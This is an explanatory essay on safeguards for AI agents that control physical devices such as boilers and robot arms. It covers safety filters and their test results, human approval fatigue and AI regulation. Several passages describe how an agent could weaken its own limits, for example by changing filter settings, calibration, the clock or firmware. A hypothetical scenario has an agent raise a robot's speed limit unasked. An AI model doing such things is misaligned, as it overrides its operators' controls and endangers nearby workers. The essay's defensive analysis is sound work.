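An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² may therefore move at 1 m/s when it has 25 cm left to stop, but only at 0.6 m/s when it has 9 cm. In the boiler, hot metal keeps heating the water after the flame goes out. If that adds 6 °C, the monitor has to act before the water reaches 79 °C to keep it below 85 °C.

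The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. An automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

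Simplex is also attractive for AI agents because it works the same way whatever causes the complex controller to misbehave. Engineers verify the monitor and the safety controller, and according to Hobbs and colleagues they don't need to repeat that work when they replace the complex controller. A boiler manufacturer could switch to a new language model without restarting a 125-day test, at least for the hazards that the safety controller covers. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for physical systems built on large general-purpose models, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from control to perception.

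Deciding when to switch is hard, because a late switch fails to prevent the accident and an early one annoys people until they disable the system. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They judged an intervention acceptable if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

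Somebody also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the water cools by a degree, it can repeatedly heat the water back to the limit. A latched system stays in the safe mode until a separate condition is met. The boiler's metal disc works this way, since a person has to press its reset button.

### Slowing down before the limit

Switching controllers is abrupt. A control barrier function instead changes the agent's command by as little as possible. It uses a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command u only if the command makes h change at a rate that satisfies:

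dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The number α sets how quickly the device may approach the edge of the safe region. Far inside the region, h is large and may fall fast, but the allowed rate shrinks to zero as h reaches zero at the edge.

Take a tank of water at temperature T with a limit of 80 °C, and let h = 80 − T. When the tank heats up by 1 °C, h falls by 1, so the condition becomes:

dT/dt ≤ α × (80 − T)

With the water at 70 °C and α = 0.1 per minute, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 10, so the agent may heat the tank by at most 1 °C per minute. At 75 °C the limit is 0.5 °C per minute, and at 79 °C it is 0.1 °C per minute. If the agent always asks for as much heat as possible, the temperature after t minutes is 80 − 10 × e^(−0.1t). That gives 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after 30, and the water never reaches 80 °C.

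The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested. At 70 °C, it leaves a request for 0.5 °C per minute unchanged and reduces a request for 3 °C per minute to 1 °C per minute. Choosing α = 1 would allow up to 10 °C per minute at 70 °C. The agent would have more freedom, but the filter would act later and have less room for error.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If something else has already heated the tank to 82 °C, h is −2 and the water must cool by at least 0.2 °C per minute. If the tank has only a heater and loses 0.1 °C per minute to the room, it cannot cool that fast. The designer needs a fallback for this case, such as switching the heater off and sounding an alarm.

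### Wrong sensors and wrong models of the device

The barrier condition is only as reliable as the reading it uses. If the sensor reads 5 °C low, water at 75 °C reads as 70 °C, so the filter allows twice the correct heating rate and lets the water approach 85 °C. An operator who knows that the sensor can be off by 5 °C can lower the filter's limit from 80 °C to 75 °C, but this loses 5 °C of usable range when the sensor is right.

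The filter also needs a model of how each command affects the device. For example, about 14 kW of heating raises the temperature of a full 200-litre tank by 1 °C per minute. If the tank is only half full, the temperature rises twice as fast. A filter that rechecks the temperature every few seconds handles this difference quite well, because it reduces the power as the reading climbs. If it sets the power only once every 10 minutes, the same 14 kW heats a full tank from 70 °C to 80 °C by the next check, but heats a half-full one to 90 °C.

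Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for a range of possible behaviour instead of relying on a single prediction. They can also check that incoming readings are plausible and that every component still sends its heartbeat signal.

The right response to a failed sensor depends on the device. The F-16 system does not intervene if a part it relies on has failed, because false navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A boiler can close its gas valve, since a cold boiler is normally safe for at least a few hours.

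### Safety filters on robots

Robots are a harder test for the filter than water tanks because it has to locate obstacles. Many robots in recent tests ran on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier filter called AEGIS to such a model without retraining it. A second model names the object most likely to be in the way. The filter then encloses that object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and calculates h from the gap between them. The team ran 1,600 simulated episodes of household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with an obstacle near the target or across the path.

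*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the method to protect against contact with the wrist and forearm as well, and to follow moving obstacles. The filter took about 2 milliseconds per step.

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which control a robot by writing a program. The main safeguard is a check outside the language model that rejects any route passing within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then plan another route. A second safeguard chooses the side from which the gripper approaches.

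| Test | Collisions without the safeguard | Collisions with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation with six kinds of obstacle motion | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation with GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 8.1% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
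| Xu and colleagues, real arm with GPT-5.5 | 55.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 65.0% |

The rows involve different robots, models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The simulations also count a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre. When Agarwal counted only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly, locates it precisely and encloses all of it. Almost a third of their episodes still ended in a collision. They attribute the collisions to errors in finding and measuring the obstacle, which violate the proof's conditions, and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

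Agarwal's filter has similar gaps. In one test, the system named the wrong object in six of 624 episodes, and the filter guarded that object instead. When no command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter logs the original command and lets it through, which is the opposite of what the overheated tank needs. Agarwal lists a safe fallback as future work.

Safeguards can help or hurt performance. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the average success rate rose because the robot stopped knocking over objects that then blocked its task. On the longest tasks, the rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, where it sometimes behaved erratically. Agarwal found a related drawback with stationary obstacles, as the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

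The results from Xu and colleagues also show why a written instruction is a poor substitute for an enforced limit. Their prompt told the agents not to touch the obstacle. The agents repeated this rule in their reasoning but still hit the obstacle, often because they reused movements learned in scenes without one. GPT-6 Astra was no safer than the older GPT-5.5. With the same tools and no safeguard, it collided in 65.6% of episodes, compared with 56.2% for GPT-5.5.

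A shield works best when it has its own source of information. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 real-world episodes with the shield on, compared with a 27.8% collision rate with it off. A sample that small is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15% with the shield on. The robot completed 61.1% of its tasks either way. The shield used a lidar sensor on the robot, so it still avoided obstacles when a separate tracking system reported the wrong position. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their constraints in words, and reports that collision rates stayed high on some tasks when the filter had to rely on camera images.

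The safeguards made collisions roughly two to eight times rarer in the tests in the table. That helps with a robot that might break a glass, but even at an 8% rate, the robot collides with something about once every 12 episodes. A robot near people also needs limits on speed and force, which work whether or not objects in front of it have been recognised on camera.

### Approving plans, commands and firmware

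Human approval is another way to stop a bad action without trusting the agent, but it depends on whether the person approving pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that people can start approving them out of habit. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe.

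A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing many of the prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. Programmers may also behave differently from householders or laboratory technicians. But the decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through, and an attacker could look for others like them.

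People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, because a programmer may reject a safe plan for being clumsy. Still, a plan gives a person something to judge. A householder can understand the purpose, duration and end state of "Heat the water to 75 °C for half an hour tonight, then return to 60 °C."

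The agent could still depart from that plan after approval, so the gateway can turn the approval into a permission that covers only those two set points and expires after the half hour. Any other command would then need a new approval, even if it seemed to fit the plan's purpose.

Requiring a person to approve individual commands helps when the commands are rare, hard to undo and slow enough to allow time for thought, such as using up the last of a blood sample. It helps little with a moving robot arm, because the movement may be over before anyone has read the request. Approval also fails when the consequence isn't clear from the request. A householder who sees "set sensor offset to −15" may approve it without realising that it disables the 85 °C limit, so the request should include a warning that the water could become 15 °C hotter than the display shows.

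There are usually days to review a firmware release and test it on a spare boiler. The approval should identify the exact file by its hash. Otherwise the agent could test one version and send another, either by mistake or because somebody had hijacked the agent. Requiring a second reviewer adds little work when releases are rare, but would be impractical for every temperature change.

### Limits that the agent cannot edit

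All these protections depend on the limits themselves staying intact. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system remains safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. That design therefore does not protect against an agent that can rewrite the decision module.

In the tank example, the agent could weaken the filter without changing the 80 °C limit, by raising α from 0.1 to 10 per minute. At 70 °C, the filter would then allow heating of 100 °C per minute, which no ordinary heater could reach. A false calibration would have a similar effect. If the agent could set the gateway's clock back, its expired permissions would become valid again. The operator therefore has to protect the filter's code and settings, the sensor's calibration, the list of permissions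 and the clock.

Separate hardware makes these limits easier to enforce. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the safety controller and the decision module on their own processing unit, so that malware in the complex controller cannot break the safety rules. The separation holds only if the agent has no other route to that unit. A forgotten maintenance password could expose the safety controller, much as an overlooked token exposed the PocketOS database.

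Firmware access removes several layers of protection at once, because the boiler's firmware contains the 85 °C limit, the count of burner starts and the watchdog. The gateway can still restrict commands to temperatures below 85 °C, but new firmware can ignore those commands.

If an agent can only send commands, an operator can work out the worst result by examining the limits on those commands, even without knowing much about the agent. Once the agent can install firmware, the worst result depends on how the agent will behave, which is much harder to establish. This is the strongest reason for keeping firmware access separate from ordinary device control.

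Permission to operate the boiler should therefore give the agent no way to change its firmware. The manufacturer could require a separate key for firmware changes, or a switch inside the casing that someone has to move by hand. Signed updates also work if the agent cannot obtain a signature. An engineer can check these protections by listing every account that can change each limit, then trying to reach those accounts with the agent's credentials.

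Fixed limits are sometimes wrong, and the agent cannot correct them itself. If the cap on burner starts keeps leaving a large family without hot water, the agent can report this and propose a higher cap, which the householder or the manufacturer can then set. F-16 pilots can choose between two levels of protection from the ground-collision system and can also switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. On a boiler run by an agent, only a person should be able to switch the limits off.

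## What do laws and official guidance require?

The laws and official guides most relevant to device access do not sort AI agents into trust levels. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by purpose, and the EU's machinery law classifies machines and their parts. A boiler manufacturer that lets only its best-tested agent install firmware is therefore applying its own policy. A competitor that skipped the testing would not break any rule about trust levels, though it might break other rules.

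Those other rules reach agents indirectly, through duties on whoever makes a machine, supplies or changes its software, or operates it.

### Guidance for industrial equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as a water plant's pumps or a building's heating. The main official guide to AI in such equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries.

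Under the guide's four principles, operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a job needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guide's most direct statement about large language models (LLMs), in a table of risks, is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible falsehoods and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the statement counts against letting a model decide whether to raise a boiler's 85 °C limit, but not against letting it suggest a maintenance date. The words "almost certainly" leave room for exceptions, but the guide describes none.

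CISA and its partners also describe where companies use AI, based on a six-level model that runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An agent working from exported data has only the first step of access to the boiler, which is reading stored measurements. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no lasting connection into the plant.

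For AI that acts on equipment, the guide recommends limiting active control without a person in the loop and keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. If AI updates control logic, the rules by which a controller runs a machine, the guide advises operators to use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. This advice is the closest the guide comes to addressing the fifth and sixth steps of access.

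The agencies point out that relying on people has a weakness, because staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually and false alarms can distract them. Operators therefore have to keep training people for a job that the AI normally does.

The guide is voluntary. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT, so an operator who wants to follow the guide has few detailed OT standards to work from.

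### Guidance for agents

CISA (2026) announced a second guide, this one about agents, on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA and four other agencies. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

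One of their invented scenarios resembles a firmware update. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. A boiler manufacturer's update agent could receive a similar request to install a patch and raise the temperature limit.

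In the guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend scoring agents' reputation and trust, and lowering an agent's trust level when it behaves unusually. They also recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. But they do not define the trust levels, explain what an agent must do to reach one, or specify what access it would gain.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies may mean that a good score lets an agent move from very simple tasks to slightly harder ones that are still low-risk, in which case no score would qualify an agent to replace a boiler's firmware. But they link their caution to immature security practices, tests and standards, so they may relax it later.

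The advice on privileges is that an agent should have only the permissions its task needs, and its credentials should expire when the job ends. It should prove its identity again before every privileged call and be unable to change its own privileges. Designers or operators classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, then decide which need human approval. Unlike Shi and colleagues' risk formula, this classification accounts for the likelihood of harm.

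The guide has little about physical effects. The agencies wrote it for IT environments, and its examples involve payments, emails and logs. It refers readers to the December 2025 guide for governance in OT, but that guide has little about agents' privileges. A company that connects an agent to a pump therefore has to combine the two guides, using the December 2025 one for the pump and this one for the agent's privileges.

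### Which machines need an independent assessment?

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Before selling a machine or putting it into service, the manufacturer must assess its risks and show that it meets essential health and safety requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out this procedure, called a conformity assessment, without an outside body.

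The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* always requires an independent assessment for six categories of machinery products. Most are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and another covers machines with such systems built in.

A vision system that learns to recognise people and stops a saw when someone comes near could fall into this category. An agent that chooses which box a robot lifts would not, even if it learns, because choosing a box is not a safety function. The law is therefore stricter about AI that guards a machine than about AI that operates one. This makes sense when a conventional guard, such as a light curtain, works independently of the agent, but less sense when the agent can change the guard's settings.

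"Self-evolving" is also hard to apply to a language model. The model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it does not learn from its work. But an agent built on the model may save notes or rewrite its own scripts, which changes its behaviour. Technical standards could settle how the term applies, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Regulation.

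Many of the devices in earlier examples are outside this law. Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include most electrical household appliances and road vehicles. The robot vacuums are therefore excluded, and a domestic gas boiler probably is too, because other product laws cover it. Machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory is also excluded. That exclusion might cover a purpose-built test bench, but probably not a robot arm bought from a catalogue.

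### When changing software makes someone the manufacturer

A company can become a machine's legal manufacturer without building anything. The European Union calls a change "substantial" if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after its first sale or use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
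4. The machine now needs significant new protective measures.

Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains the last condition more narrowly. The machine must need extra guards or safety devices that require changes to its existing safety circuit, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough. Whoever makes a substantial change takes on the manufacturer's legal role and must carry out a new conformity assessment, which need not repeat tests on connected machines that the change does not affect. Ordinary repairs do not count as substantial changes, and the Regulation exempts non-professionals who modify a machine for personal use.

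Under the second condition, the original manufacturer can remain responsible for some software changes. Its risk assessment must cover updates it already foresees and any intended change in how autonomously the machine behaves. If the manufacturer designs a robot to run at any speed up to 1 m/s and assesses that whole range, a later change from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s is a planned use of the robot.

The essential requirements also oblige the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in the software it needs to run safely. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must store data about each decision the software takes, according to *The new Machinery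 Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association CEMA. These duties resemble the engineering advice to keep limits where an agent cannot edit them, although they apply no matter who makes the change.

### Could a file of limits be a safety component?

Under the Model Hardware Standard, a robot's supplier can write a file that limits how fast and how far an AI may move the robot's arm. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that such a file may count as a regulated safety component in Europe, but the law supports this only in a narrow case.

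Under the European Union's text, software counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function and its supplier places it on the market independently. A file that only gives the model a safe speed is much like a manual, because the model can still command a faster one. A program that reads the file and blocks faster commands is more likely to count as performing a safety function. Even then, if the robot's own safety controller already enforces the same limit, people may not be relying on the file for protection.

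It also matters who supplies the file. If the robot's manufacturer includes it with the arm, the file is part of the machine, and the manufacturer assesses both together. A laboratory that writes a file for its own arm has not placed anything on the market. The suggestion fits best when a separate company supplies a speed limiter for other companies' robots and those customers rely on it to protect people. The rule could still apply if the company gave the limiter away, because a product can be placed on the market free of charge.

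TNW also links the suggestion to categories for which a manufacturer's own declaration is no longer enough. A file of fixed numbers does not learn, so it would not fall into the self-evolving category even if it were a safety component. Its supplier would have to assess it but would not need an independent body to do so. An independent body could be required if the limiter used machine learning to choose a safe speed from camera pictures.

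### Firmware updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including many household devices that the Machinery Regulation does not cover. It requires products sold in the EU to have some protections that NIST's firmware guidelines only recommend.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must distribute security updates promptly, securely and usually free of charge. Where appropriate, the product must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must also protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes and, where feasible, separate security updates from updates that add features.

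The duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents began on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act does not restrict who or what may write an update. A boiler manufacturer could have an agent draft the firmware, sign it and send it out, and the manufacturer would be responsible for the result. The ban on unauthorised changes does little to limit an agent with a valid key, because the device will treat its changes as authorised, so an operator still has to decide whether the agent should have that key.

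Automatic updates also affect the argument for restricting firmware access, because a householder can deny an agent permission to change the boiler's firmware while the manufacturer installs new versions overnight. The householder's permissions do not limit an agent that works for the manufacturer.

### Vehicle software under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024.

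A carmaker must have an approved system for managing software updates. It must record which software versions each vehicle uses, check whether an update is compatible, and assess whether it affects safety or any function the authorities have approved. It must also protect the update from tampering. For wireless updates, it must inform the user and make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

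The United States does not apply Regulation 156, so the faulty Jeep update there fell under US recall rules instead. The regulation's requirement to recover from a failed update might not have helped, because the Jeeps could start normally and lose power later on the road. The safety assessment before release would have had a better chance of finding the fault. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 156 places its duties on the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

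### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act places its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed purposes and some AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

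The Omnibus also exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Without this change, the manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component might have had to follow two sets of technical rules. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the EU aims to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

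From January 2027 until the Commission's specific rules for high-risk AI in machinery apply, a manufacturer must meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, including independent assessment of self-evolving safety components. It may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that it complies.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The system's provider must now intend it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance do not qualify. This keeps a scheduling assistant from being classified as high-risk just because it runs inside a machine. But because the classification depends on intended purpose, a provider can describe an agent as an efficiency tool even if its permissions let it change a safety limit, which could cause harm.

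### An agent raises a robot's speed limit

Suppose a factory buys a robot arm after January 2027. People work nearby, so the manufacturer has set a limit of 0.25 m/s, and a light curtain stops the arm when somebody approaches. The factory also uses an agent from another company to increase output. One night the agent finds that the arm is slowing down production, and raises the limit to 1 m/s. Nobody asked it to do this. (The figures are illustrative.)

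If the arm brakes at 2 m/s², its braking time rises from 0.125 to 0.5 seconds. In the formula for placing safeguards, the extra 0.375 seconds adds 600 mm to the required distance at a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s. If the curtain had no distance to spare, it is now 600 mm too close to the arm.

The change meets the first three conditions for a substantial modification because it is digital, the manufacturer did not foresee it, and it increases an existing risk. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the room, even though the agent's action is the same. If the factory can keep the new speed by moving the curtain back 60 cm, the change may not count as substantial. If a wall is in the way and the factory must wire a new scanner into the safety circuit, it probably does.

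| Rule | Who answers | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, for the robot as sold | The robot's manufacturer | Whether the control system should have blocked a dangerous setting |
| Machinery Regulation, if the change is substantial | Probably the factory | A new conformity assessment before the robot runs at the new speed |
| EU law on work equipment | The factory, as employer | Keeping the robot safe for its workers |
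| Cyber Resilience Act, once its main duties apply | The robot's manufacturer | Any security flaw in the robot that made the change possible |
| AI Act | Probably nobody directly | The agent's stated purpose is higher output |
| UN Regulation 156 | Nobody | The robot is not a road vehicle |
| CISA's guidance on OT | The factory, voluntarily | Human involvement and a safe fallback |

The agent's developer hardly appears in the table. It could become responsible under the Machinery Regulation if it supplied the agent as a safety component, or if its own staff made the change. A worker injured by the arm might also sue the developer, depending on liability law and the contracts between the companies.

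The Machinery Regulation makes the person who carries out a substantial modification responsible for it, but contains no guidance on applying this rule when an agent acts without instructions. The factory is the most natural party to hold responsible, because it installed the agent and gave it access. But the factory could argue that the developer promised an agent that would leave safety settings alone, or that the robot's manufacturer should have locked the setting. If an attacker had hijacked the agent, the factory could also argue that the attacker was responsible.

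Timing is also a difficulty, because the law requires somebody to assess a substantial change before the machine goes back into service, but the agent can raise the limit while the arm is moving. By the time an engineer reads the log in the morning, the robot may have run for hours without the required assessment. If the agent has restored the old limit by then, it is unclear whether the change still needs to be assessed.

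None of these rules specifies how many hours an agent must work without a dangerous error before a factory may give it access to the speed limit, so the factory has to set that threshold itself.
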